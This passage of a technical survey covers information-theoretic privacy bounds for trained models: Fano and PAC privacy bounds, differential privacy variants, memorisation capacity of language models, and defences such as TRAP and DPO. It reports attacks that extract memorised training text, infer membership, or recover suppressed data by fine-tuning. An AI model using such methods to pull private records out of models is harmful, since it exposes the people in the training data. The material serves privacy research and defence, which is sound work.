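Every answer must also pass through the restricted layer. Users who can download activations from an earlier layer can bypass it, and perhaps so can users who can fine-tune the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a hosted model from OpenAI, and then measured how much of various books it reproduced in runs of five or more words. Fine-tuning raised the share of each book it reproduced by a factor of between 2.5 and more than 15. For 51 of the books, the fine-tuning text consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami, so the model's weights must have kept the other authors' words from its original training, even though it did not normally output them.

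The other risk is that somebody steals the weights of a hosted model. A bottleneck on the model's outputs would then no longer protect the people in the training data, but a limit on the information in the weights would still apply to the stolen copy.

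## What a limit in bits guarantees against an attacker

A thief who copies a model's weights usually wants something specific, such as a patient's diagnosis or account number. A limit on leakage helps the patient only if it also limits the thief's chance of getting that item. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, uses the limit on leakage to calculate a limit on that chance.

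Suppose the secret S is equally likely to be any of M values, and let p be the probability that the attacker's best guess is right. After seeing the weights, the attacker still has log₂ M − I(S;W) bits of uncertainty about S. Two answers would remove it. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth at most 1 bit. The other, needed only if the guess is wrong, is the correct value, which is worth at most log₂ M bits. So

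log₂ M − I(S;W) ≤ 1 + (1 − p)·log₂ M,

which rearranges to

p ≤ [I(S;W) + 1] / log₂ M.

If a secret has 30 bits, about as many as a random nine-digit account number, and the model leaks 1 bit about it, an attacker's chance of recovering it exactly is at most 2/30, or 6.7%.

This version is loose. It allows a 3.3% chance of success even when nothing leaks, although a blind guess succeeds less than one time in a billion. It counts the first answer as a full bit, when that answer carries only h(p) bits. Correcting this gives the condition 30p − h(p) ≤ 1, which limits the chance to 4.2%. No general bound can do better, because randomised response with a billion possible answers leaks exactly 1 bit when it reports the true secret 4.2% of the time and a random wrong value otherwise.

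Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, extend the result to any attack and any prior knowledge. Let a be the best success rate an attacker could have without the weights, and p the success rate with them. Then, in nats,

p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − a)] ≤ I(D;W).

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and a. To prove the bound, suppose the attacker instead receives weights trained on an independent dataset, so the success rate is at most a. By definition, I(D;W) is the divergence between the real pairing of data and weights and this unrelated pairing. Whether the attack succeeds is a function of the pair, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between the two success rates is at most I(D;W). Success can mean recovering a record, guessing most of a name or detecting membership. If the attacker also has background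 knowledge K, the same bound holds with I(D;W|K) on the right and a as the best success rate achievable from K alone.

How much one bit helps an attacker therefore depends on how hard the secret was to guess. One bit can raise the chance of success from one in a billion to 4.2%, from 1% to 28%, or from 50% to 100%. A simpler form of the bound limits the gain, p − a, to √(I/2). It works well for coin flips but allows a success rate of up to 59% on the 30-bit secret.

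Spreading a leak over many people lowers each person's risk. In an example from Xiao and Devadas, each record takes one of 100 equally likely values, and the output carries 1 nat of information about the whole dataset. An attacker can then correctly guess a given record's value at most 36% of the time. If the algorithm treats all records alike, this limit falls to 17% with 10 records and to 6% with 50.

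### Three ways to leak one bit

All these limits are averages over everything the training rule might release. Suppose a rule publishes the 30-bit secret in full one time in 30 and a blank otherwise. It leaks 30 × 1/30 = 1 bit on average, so a one-bit cap allows a 3.3% chance of complete disclosure. The attacker also knows when the secret has been disclosed, whereas an attacker who sees the noisy copy is right 4.2% of the time but cannot tell when.

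A third rule always publishes the first of the secret's 30 binary digits. It too leaks 1 bit, and the chance of recovering the whole secret stays at about two in a billion. But if the first digit records whether a patient has HIV, the attacker learns the patient's status for certain.

A low average leak per person can also hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Suppose a hospital holds a million records of 30 random bits each, and publishes one of them, chosen at random, with the patient's name. The release carries 30 bits about the database, or 0.00003 bits per record. That average is irrelevant to the patient whose record was published, and to a legal test that applies to every individual. A model that memorises a few records word for word and little of the rest leaks in roughly this way.

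The number of bits leaked also depends on the distribution the developer assumes. If 1% of patients have a condition and the hospital publishes one patient's status unchanged, the release leaks 0.08 bits on average. If the attacker knows the patient attends a clinic where half the patients have the condition, the same release leaks one bit. The 0.08 figure is correct for a patient drawn at random from the population but far too low for anyone at that clinic.

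Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, studied a publisher who estimates the distribution from n samples and designs the release rule for that estimate. For several leakage measures, including the probability of a correct guess, the gap between the intended and actual guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For mutual information, they cite a similar bound with an extra factor of log n. They also propose rules that meet the privacy limit for every distribution near the estimate. These rules cover sampling error but not an attacker who knows more about a particular patient than the publisher's sample shows.

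### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the problem by making no assumption about the data. Call two datasets d and d′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A training rule is ε-differentially private, or ε-DP, if for every pair of neighbours and every set A of possible weights,

P(W ∈ A | d) ≤ e^ε · P(W ∈ A | d′).

It is (ε,δ)-DP if

P(W ∈ A | d) ≤ e^ε · P(W ∈ A | d′) + δ.

The first version is called "pure" DP and the second "approximate" DP. Randomised response and the Gibbs rule with a fixed prior satisfy pure DP. Under pure DP, if an attacker knows every record but one, seeing the trained weights changes their odds between two candidate values of the last record by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the weights are.

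The rules that leak 1 bit about a 30-bit secret give very different results under this test. The noisy copy is ε-DP with ε = 17.7, which is almost no protection. The rule that publishes the secret one time in 30 is not ε-DP for any ε, because an output that names one secret has probability 1/30 under that secret and zero under every other, and no multiple of zero reaches 1/30. It is, however, (0, 1/30)-DP. The rule that always publishes the first digit needs δ = 1. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* notes that publishing one of n records at random gives δ = 1/n, so the hospital that exposes one patient in a million satisfies approximate DP with δ = 0.000001. For this reason practitioners usually choose δ far below 1/n.

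Both kinds of guarantee yield a ceiling on membership inference. If the odds of membership are even beforehand, (ε,δ)-DP limits the attacker's success rate to

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

Differential privacy (DP) with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 limits an attacker's success rate to 88.1%, the same ceiling that Xiao and Devadas's bound gives for a leakage of 0.33 nats. The DP ceiling applies to every record in every possible dataset, but Xiao and Devadas's applies only on average, under the distribution that the developer used to compute the 0.33 nats.

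### How much a private model can hold in total

Pure DP also limits the total information in the weights. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing at most n records one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of given weights by at most e^ε. The probability of the weights under one dataset is therefore at most e^(εn) times their average probability over all datasets. I(W;D) is the average logarithm of that ratio, so

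I(W;D) ≤ εn nats.

With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 records, the weights hold at most 1,000 nats of information, or 0.14 bits per record. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) gives a version of this bound with an extra factor of three.

The argument fails for approximate DP because the additive term also grows with the number of records changed. For two datasets that differ in k records, δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this exceeds 1 when k is 13 or more, so the guarantee is empty for those datasets.

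De proves that no better argument can remove this weakness. De takes databases of n yes-or-no records and picks about 2^((1−η)n) of them, for some small η, such that any two differ in many places. A specially built query returns 80n numbers. Changing one record moves each number by at most 1, but the answers for any two of the chosen databases are far apart. Gaussian noise large enough for (ε,δ)-DP, with δ exponentially small in n, hides a change of one record but is too small to move an answer closer to that of a wrong database. An attacker who picks the database with the nearest answer recovers every record with near certainty, so the release leaks at least (1 − 2η)n of the n bits. De calls this class of queries contrived, and ordinary private training may well leak far less. But a developer who knows only ε and δ cannot rule out such a leak.

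### Differential privacy as mutual information

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, found a quantity in bits that does match differential privacy. Let Xᵢ be the i-th record. Their condition, mutual-information DP, is

max I(Xᵢ; W | all other records) ≤ ε nats,

where the maximum runs over every record i and every possible distribution of the database. The conditioning gives the attacker all the other records, and the maximum removes the assumed distribution.

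"Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint" (Cuff and Yu, 2016) studies a limit on how much the output, here the trained weights, reveals about any one record given all the others, whatever the data distribution. It proves that ε-DP implies this condition with a limit of min(ε, ε²) nats, and that a limit of ε nats implies (0, √(2ε))-DP. To see why the second holds, consider any two neighbouring datasets, and suppose the data are one or the other with some probability. The conditional information is then what the weights reveal about which dataset was used. If it is small, no test can separate the two well, and since the pair was arbitrary, this holds for all neighbours.

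Approximate DP implies mutual-information DP only if each record, or the output, has finitely many possible values. Approximate DP allows a rule that publishes a whole secret with probability δ. This rule leaks δ times the length of the secret, which has no limit if records can be arbitrarily long. Records stored on a computer have a maximum length, so the equivalence holds for real training data, but the converted guarantee gets weaker as the records get longer.

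The conversion is also poor in the other direction. A cap of 0.01 nats guarantees only δ ≤ 0.14, and reducing δ to one in a million this way requires a cap of 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. Mutual-information DP still averages over outputs, so the hospital that publishes one record in a million passes with a leakage of 0.00003 bits per record.

An attacker who knows less about a database can sometimes learn more from a release. Suppose all of a hospital's patients have the same value for some yes-or-no attribute, for example because they drank from the same contaminated well, and the hospital publishes the average with a little noise, enough for ε-DP. An attacker who knows every value but one can already infer the last and learns nothing from the release, while a stranger learns everyone's value. The same is true of De's construction, where all the records but one determine the last. If the records are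 independent, knowing less gives no such advantage, because the chain rule limits the total leakage to the sum of what the release leaks about each record given the others. At ε = 0.1 each of these terms is at most 0.005 nats, so 10,000 independent records leak at most 50 nats in total, compared with the 1,000 that pure DP allows in general.

Pairs of records can also be a weak point. Cuff and Yu describe a rule that takes two records and usually outputs nothing. With a small probability ε, it outputs their common value if they are equal and the word "different" if they are not. Someone who knows one record learns at most whether the other matches it, which is no more than ε bits, but someone who knows neither can learn both in full, and this leakage can grow without limit as the records get longer. In training data, the equal pair could be a patient's note that appears twice.

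The leakage that information-bottleneck objectives minimise, I(W;D_p), does not condition on the other records or take a maximum over distributions, so even a value of zero does not imply DP. A model that reports whether two fair coins match leaks nothing about either coin, but changing one coin always changes the output, which violates ε-DP for every ε. DP does not guarantee low leakage either, because an ε-DP average over the village leaks nearly a full bit about each resident.

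### Choosing the secret

Pure DP protects every part of every record equally, which costs accuracy when only one attribute is sensitive. Pufferfish privacy is a generalisation in which the developer chooses what to hide. In Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), *Pufferfish Privacy*, the condition has a form close to Cuff and Yu's:

max I(g(D); W | u(D)) ≤ ε nats.

Here g(D) is the secret, u(D) is information the attacker may already have, and the maximum runs over the chosen secrets and a class of plausible data distributions. In the paper's example, a company publishes the average salary in each department and wants to hide whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. Last year's averages are already public. For the hospital whose model learns from liver tests, g(D) would be the histories of alcohol abuse and u(D) the test results. The condition then caps the conditional leakage I(W;D_p|D_u)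 for every distribution in the class, rather than for a single assumed one. If the class contains every distribution and each record is a secret, with all the other records as u(D), the condition is mutual-information DP.

A small class of data distributions permits less noise but does not protect people whose data fall outside it. Ordinary Pufferfish privacy with parameter ε always implies the mutual-information version, with the mutual information capped at the smaller of ε and ε²/2. Nuradha and Goldfeld prove that the mutual-information version implies approximate Pufferfish privacy when the class contains every distribution.

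The noise can also depend on how much the published quantity varies over plausible datasets. Standard DP noise depends on the largest change one record could cause, which may be infinite for a quantity such as income even when the variance is finite. But the noise that Nuradha and Goldfeld's basic method requires grows linearly with the number of published values, which would ruin a model with billions of weights. They suggest projecting the output onto fewer dimensions before adding noise.

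Leakage about a chosen secret can't always be added up across releases, because the secret does not determine the rest of the data. For example, suppose one release reports whether two coins match and a later one reports the second coin. Neither reveals the first coin on its own, but together they do. For releases with independent noise, Nuradha and Goldfeld therefore add a term for what the releases reveal about each other. The leakages add up without this term if the developer measures each one given all the earlier releases. Cuff and Yu's condition avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker already knows the second coin, so the first release counts as leaking a full bit.

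### Leakage outcome by outcome

To rule out rare disclosures, a guarantee has to hold for each possible release. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, use a measure defined for a single outcome w. Consider any feature of the secret, such as its first digit or whether it is even. An attacker can guess that feature with some probability beforehand and a higher one after seeing w. The pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such increase, as a ratio, over all features. It reduces to

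log₂ max over s of P(s|w)/P(s).

Maximal leakage, an earlier measure, averages the ratio over outcomes before taking the logarithm. The three rules each leak 1 bit of mutual information about a uniform 30-bit secret, but they have quite different values on these measures.

| Release | Chance of exact recovery | DP parameter ε | Maximal leakage (bits) | Highest pointwise leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
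| Whole secret, one time in 30 | 3.3% | None | 25.1 | 30 |
| Noisy copy, right 4.2% of the time | 4.2% | 17.7 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| First digit, always | Two in a billion | None | 1 | 1 |

A cap of a few bits on pointwise leakage would forbid the first two rules and allow the third. A cap of c bits means that no release can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing any feature by more than 2^c. With c = 3, a feature that the attacker could guess one time in a million stays below one in 100,000, but a feature that the attacker could already guess with even odds gets no protection. Saeidian and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they think privacy should hide what is particular to one dataset and allow disclosure of facts that hold for the population with high probability.

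Saeidian and colleagues apply the idea to an old objection by Dwork and Naor, who argued that no useful release can protect against every attacker's background knowledge. Suppose a survey publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, and an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average. The attacker learns Gross's height even if she was never in the survey. DP permits this because it protects only people in the data, while Saeidian and colleagues permit it because the average is a fact about the population.

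Pure DP also has equivalent formulations in terms of pointwise leakage. In one, the attacker knows every record but one, and ε is an upper bound on the pointwise leakage about that record, in nats, for every prior and every outcome. Leakage calculated for a single prior still depends on that prior. If only 1% of patients have a first digit of 1, an output that reveals this digit has a pointwise leakage of 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit if half of patients had it.

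### Noise fitted to a budget

PAC privacy, Xiao and Devadas's framework, starts from the attacker's success rate and works back to the noise. (The initials stand for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory.) The developer states a distribution over datasets, a definition of a successful attack and a maximum success rate, then converts that rate into a budget in nats with the KL bound. For an algorithm that always gives the same output on the same data, noise is added as follows:

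1. Draw many datasets from the distribution and run the algorithm on each.
2. Measure how much the outputs vary, and in which directions.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the real output, with more noise in the directions that vary more.

If the output has variance λᵢ in direction i and the noise has variance vᵢ, the leakage is at most

½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/vᵢ).

Setting vᵢ = √λᵢ · Σ√λⱼ keeps this sum below half a nat, because ln(1 + x) never exceeds x. The total noise variance is then (Σ√λᵢ)², which is 1 for 1,000 weights that vary in a single direction with variance 1, and a million if all 1,000 vary independently with variance 1 each. A stable algorithm therefore needs little noise, however many weights it has, and the developer does not have to analyse how it works. The developer estimates the variances from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level. Pure DP implies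 a limit of this kind for any distribution over datasets, but a PAC guarantee does not in general imply DP.

Training a language model many times to measure billions of variances takes too much computation, so several 2026 papers look for targets that need less. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies the budget to a model's predictions instead of its weights, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies it to text that a model generates token by token. The total leakage is hard to bound when there are many releases about one fixed secret. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, earlier results required queries chosen in advance or a fresh secret at every step, or else gave a total leakage bound that grew with the square of the number of steps.

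Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the budget to fine-tuning language models in *PACZero*. They draw 128 random subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in exactly half of them, and secretly choose one subset as the training set. At each step, the method picks a random direction in weight space and measures whether a small move in that direction raises or lowers the loss on each subset. If the result is the same for all 128, the method moves the weights accordingly, which reveals nothing about which subset is the secret one. Otherwise, it sends the secret subset's result through a noisy channel that fits the remaining budget. After each release, it updates the odds that an ideal attacker would assign to each subset, so that it can add up the leakage correctly.

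In the strictest version the budget is zero, and the method follows the majority of the subsets whenever they disagree. Ertan and colleagues tested this version on four models and two tasks. A Llama model with eight billion weights classified the sentiment of 92.8% of test sentences correctly. The same kind of training without privacy reached 92.4%, and the best DP method at ε = 2 reached 93.8%. On a question-answering task, an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights scored 77.1, against 82.9 for that DP method. Across all 16 settings, the zero-budget version was never more than 2 points below the non-private version. With a smaller OPT model, the zero-budget version reached 90.1% on sentiment, while no DP run at ε of 1 or less exceeded 86.9%. Nine membership attacks did no better than chance at telling the secret subset's records from the rest of the pool.

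The zero refers only to the identity of the secret subset. In the majority version, the model trains on all 1,000 records regardless of the secret draw, and the guarantee does not cover what the model reveals about those records. Ertan and colleagues state this limitation and leave open how much an attacker who does not know the pool could learn about it. By contrast, DP with ε = δ = 0 would require the weights not to depend on the records at all.

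The design does limit leakage about the pool in another way, because each step moves the weights a fixed distance forwards or backwards along a random direction, and the records influence only the sign. If the developer chooses the starting weights and all the settings without using the records, the weights after 1,000 steps can hold at most 1,000 bits about the records, whatever their distribution. That averages 1 bit per record, but it is enough to hold 33 secrets of 30 bits in full.

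## How much models retain and when accuracy requires it

PACZero limits what the weights can retain about the records to one bit per training step. Ordinary training has no such limit, and the upper bounds that KL penalties give can be a thousand times too high. A lower bound is easier to get, by measuring how much a trained model helps compress its own training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *How much do language models memorize?*

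A language model can compress text, using −log₂ p bits to encode a text to which it gives probability p. The number of bits a model holds about a record is the length of the record's code without the model minus its length with the model. For ordinary text, part of this saving comes from general knowledge of the language, so Morris and colleagues began with data that contain nothing general to learn. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding one without the model takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and only information stored in the weights can shorten the code.

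Morris and colleagues trained networks with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, for a million steps each, on datasets of increasing size. Each network memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total amount of information memorised levelled off, and they took this plateau as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, enough to store about 35,700 of the training sequences in full. Networks averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Training may not find the best possible weights, so the true capacity could be higher.

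If the same rate holds for eight billion weights, they can store about 29 billion bits, compared with the 128 billion their file size allows. Spread over 10,000 patient records, 29 billion bits is 360 kilobytes per record, or roughly 60,000 words of plain text, so limited capacity does not protect a hospital's records. Capacity is much tighter for the data a large model sees before any fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits per token, or about 190 bits for a novel of 100,000 tokens. Yet El Zein and colleagues extracted about 1,500 overlapping stretches of *Animal Farm* from a Llama model with eight billion weights. The average is a poor guide to how much a model retains of a famous book, which probably appears many times in the training text.

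### From random strings to real text

On real text, the code "without the model" has to reflect what anyone could know about such text. Morris and colleagues use a second language model, the reference, to supply it. The number of bits that the weights hold about a text x is then

max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)).

If the model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the reference gives it 2⁻¹⁶⁰, the weights hold 60 bits about it. This estimates the memorised part in Achille and Soatto's split, I(W;D|θ), which is the information the weights hold about the dataset beyond facts about its source. If the records are independent, the information about each one adds up to at most the total for the dataset. The count may be too low because the reference was a larger model trained on data that included the same passages, and it may have memorised some of them too. The count also misses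 anything in the weights that doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on deduplicated web text. The amount memorised grew with the dataset until the data contained about as many bits as the network could store, and then fell. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a network with no room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. A 32-token prompt was enough to extract every training passage with the smallest datasets, but with the largest, prompts extracted training passages no more often than unseen ones.

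Membership inference kept working after extraction failed. In some cases an attack that only compared losses scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, on a network from which no passage could be extracted. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this score from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then tested it on a GPT-2 model with 1.56 billion weights. The attack scored 0.96 with 18.9 million training sequences (about 300 bits of capacity each) and 0.55 with 171 million (about 33 bits each). By this formula, the attack should fail on the average training text of most current language models, because their training sets are so large.

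However, some people can be at high risk even when the average risk is low. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu et al., 2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which a membership-inference attack barely beat chance overall but determined almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used for training. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Where memorised data sits in the weights

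If shared knowledge and memorised records occupied different parts of a network, a developer could remove the records and keep the knowledge. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this idea with the Fisher information matrix. The matrix for a dataset is the average of one matrix per example:

F = (1/n) Σ Fₓ.

In the average over n examples, a direction in weight space that affects the predictions for every example keeps its full size, while one that matters to only one example shrinks by a factor of n. Ranking directions by their size in F should therefore put shared knowledge at the top and memorised examples near the bottom.

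Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network until it classified every training image correctly. Then, one layer at a time, they kept only the part of the weights that lay along the top k directions. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on the real photographs, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as k increased, so no choice of k preserved accuracy on the photographs while removing it on the noise.

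In another experiment they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they kept only the top directions, the network often reverted to the true labels, well above chance. This worked best when they computed F from the correctly labelled photographs alone. When they included the mislabelled ones and applied the method to the whole network, the separation failed. A hospital would therefore need to know which records are idiosyncratic before it could use the method to remove them. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that the method cannot delete a chosen record, so a hospital could not use it to fulfil a patient's deletion request. Their results do help explain why Golatkar and colleagues' scrubbing, which adds most noise where the Fisher information is low, mainly damages what the network knows about particular images.

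### What raises memorisation in fine-tuning

The dataset in fine-tuning is usually small compared with the model's capacity, so the training procedure largely determines how much the model memorises. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured this by splitting each dataset into random halves and training one model on each. Their score for a token is

log p_model(token) − log p_reference(token),

where the reference is the model trained on the other half. Both models learn whatever the two halves have in common, so it cancels out. What remains is what the model learned from its own records. Averaged over all the tokens that the models learn to predict, the expected score equals the gap between test loss and training loss, which Xu and Raginsky bound in terms of I(W;D).

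The experiments used three kinds of data: student essays with annotated names and contact details, synthetic job applications, and real medical cases with made-up patient identifiers attached. Memorisation rose with the learning rate and fell with the number of training examples. It also kept rising long after the loss on held-out data had stopped improving. In one set of 35 matched comparisons, a model whose training stopped at the best held-out loss gave the secret 2.6 times the probability the secret received for unseen people. With further training, the ratio was 112. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best held-out loss.

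How much the model memorised also depended on the difficulty of the task. In one test, the model had to produce each job applicant's portal number, which an unstated rule determined from six facts in the file. When the rule was a simple lookup, the model learned it within a few epochs (passes through the data) and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised each applicant's number, because that was the only way to lower the training loss.

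Rare secrets were most at risk of being memorized. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples containing unguessable four-digit numbers into 2,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the 20 examples alone reached its best held-out loss after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept the held-out loss improving for about ten epochs, which gave the model more time to memorize the secrets. The probability ratio for the secrets was 66 times higher in the mixture than alone for a model with 70 million weights, and 15 times higher for one with 160 million. A good validation loss is therefore no evidence that rare records are safe.

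How often a name appears in the data only partly predicts whether a model memorises it. In Szep and colleagues' study of the Munich discharge summaries, a name's frequency explained only 24% of the variation in how often their attack extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. An ideal learner would store a frequent name first, as the rough calculation for the information penalty assumed. In real training, memorisation evidently also depends on the surrounding text, and Szep and colleagues suspect that it depends on how useful the name is to the task as well.

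### TRAP and other defences

Since the score is easy to compute during training, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues turned it into a penalty. TRAP (target reference advantage penalty) minimises, for each token,

−log p_model + w · max(0, log p_model − log p_reference − τ).

The reference stays fixed. A token trains the model as usual until its log-probability exceeds the reference's by more than the tolerance τ. Beyond that, the penalty multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − w, so a weight of 1 cancels the gradient towards further memorisation and a larger weight reverses it. Achille and Soatto's networks should also stop memorising random labels at a penalty of one nat per nat of information, but TRAP penalises only information that the reference lacks. If every token of an eight-token phone number stays within a tolerance of 0.05, the model assigns the number at most e^0.4, or about 1.5, times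 the probability that the reference does.

The table compares TRAP, at a weight of 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, with three alternatives. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. Loss is averaged over new examples, in nats per token. The leakage score is the best result of four membership tests, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few secrets to test, scores up to about 0.17 on the essays and 0.26 elsewhere could be due to chance.

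| Method | Essays: loss | Essays: leakage | Diagnoses: loss | Diagnoses: leakage | Rare numbers: loss | Rare numbers: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.48 | 0.62 | 2.07 | 0.84 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 3.11 | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| Differential privacy | 3.73 | 0.17 | 4.57 | 0.09 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| TRAP | 3.55 | 0.12 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

Without any defence, the losses were about 3.5, 2.28 and 0.012, and leakage on the essays was 0.71. Dropout and most other standard remedies for overfitting hardly changed leakage. Differential privacy reduced it to about chance but also greatly reduced accuracy. An untrained model has a loss of 3.9 on the essays, so the private model lost more than half of what fine-tuning had gained. The privacy parameter ε was 8 for the essays and diagnoses and 64 for the rare numbers. Even 8 is too high for the formal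 guarantee to rule out a nearly perfect attack, so the low leakage is an experimental finding.

LoRA alone did about as well as TRAP on the essays. TRAP's advantage was clearest on the rare numbers, where it removed nearly all the measurable leakage while raising the loss by about 0.002 nats. Using both on the rare numbers gave a loss of 0.008, lower than with no defence, and a leakage of 0.14. On the diagnoses, which came from only 20 training cases, TRAP raised the loss by 0.46 nats and still left some leakage.

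TRAP has no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it. The released model learns from only half the data, and the penalty can't act on a secret that occurs in both halves, because the reference model learns it too. A hospital would therefore have to put all of a patient's records in the same half, and a doctor who signed hundreds of reports would get little protection.

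Szep and colleagues tested different defences on the Munich summaries. UnDial, an unlearning method, trains the finished model to give names a lower probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer text with the names masked. The names used for this training did not overlap with the names tested. In the table, the plan score measures how closely the follow-up plans match the real ones. The name counts show how many names the model completed correctly when given the preceding text and the first letter, with the number of distinct names in brackets. The figures for the one-billion-weight model are averages over repeated runs, and those for the eight-billion-weight model come from a single run.

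| Method | 1 billion: plan score | 1 billion: names | 8 billion: plan score | 8 billion: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 (14) | 0.739 | 48 (29) |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 (13) | 0.715 | 50 (29) |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 29 (14) | 0.635 | 51 (22) |
| DPO | 0.721 | 31 (13) | 0.701 | 3 (3) |

For the smaller model, each method cut the total by a third or more, but the number of distinct names stayed close to the untuned model's 15. Much of the total therefore probably consists of repeated guesses at a few common names. The total for ordinary fine-tuning also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 26). In the larger model, only DPO made a clear difference.

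In a fourth method, Szep and colleagues alternated ordinary training steps with steps that discouraged names. In the one run they report, the smaller model completed 6,841 names, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to conflict between the two training objectives.

DPO changes what a model prefers to write, but the names may still be in its weights. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on its own guesses could bring back email addresses it had stopped revealing, though this was much less effective after explicit unlearning.

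### When accurate models have to memorise

In all these experiments, early stopping or a penalty could remove some of the leakage with little loss of accuracy, so that part was unnecessary. But accuracy sometimes requires memorisation. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove this for two simplified tasks, one modelled on predicting the next word and the other on labelling images.

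In the labelling task, the population consists of many groups, and each record is a string of d bits. Each group has a small set of positions at which all its members have the same values, chosen at random for that group. At every other position, each member's bit is a fair coin flip. The learner gets n records with their group labels and has to name the group of each new record. It knows how the groups are generated but not which positions any group fixes.

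Suppose a record has 10,000 bits, its group fixes 500 of them, and the rest are random. Suppose also that the training set has only one record from the group. Nothing in that record distinguishes the fixed bits from the random ones. But a new record from the group will match it at all 500 fixed positions and about half the others, or about 5,250 in total, while a record from outside the group will match it at about 5,000, give or take 50. Comparing the new record with the stored one therefore identifies the group reliably.

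If the model stored only 1,000 of the bits, a member would match at about 525 of them and a stranger at about 500, give or take 16. With 10,000 groups to choose from, each with one partly stored record, more than 500 wrong groups would typically match better than the right one. The model cannot keep only the useful bits, because one record is not enough to identify them.

Perhaps some cleverer summary would be enough. Brown and colleagues rule this out with communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem together. Their argument has four steps:

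1. Alice holds one training record and Bob holds one new record. Alice may send Bob a single message, and Bob must then decide whether the two records come from the same group.
2. When the signal is barely large enough to detect, as in the example, Alice's message must carry a number of bits about the record that is proportional to d. The proof uses a version of a known problem in which two parties have to decide whether their strings match at slightly more or slightly fewer than half the positions.
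3. An accurate learner would give Alice such a message. She would include her record in a training set and send Bob the trained model, so the model must carry that many bits about the record.
4. If there are about as many groups as records, roughly 37% of the records will be the only one from their group. This argument applies to most of them, so the requirement adds up to a constant fraction of the whole dataset.

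The result is that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible satisfies

I(W;D|P) ≥ c·n·d,

where P is the full description of the population and c is a constant. Conditioning on P means that none of these bits are general facts about the groups. They are details of the particular records in the training set, most of them useless for any prediction. The bound holds for every training method and every kind of model. For the next-symbol task, Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate model must hold nearly all the information in a large subset of the records. They conjecture that the same is true of the labelling task.

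These results concern information and do not prove that an attacker could extract the records with a practical amount of computation. But when Brown and colleagues trained small classifiers on synthetic data from the labelling task, simple attacks that could only query the classifiers were very successful at reconstructing the single records. The proofs assume that the groups are independent, which is unrealistic for language or images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as useful and useless details occur together and the learner cannot tell them apart.

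Accuracy requires the model to retain less as data accumulate. With ten records from one group, a position that the group does not fix has the same value in all ten with probability 1/512, so the learner can discard all but about 19 of the 9,500 useless positions. Describing which 500 positions the group fixes, and their values, takes about 3,400 bits, all of it information about the group as a whole. A learner that already knew the population could write down the best classifier without looking at the data, so its leakage would be zero.

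### The limits of least privilege

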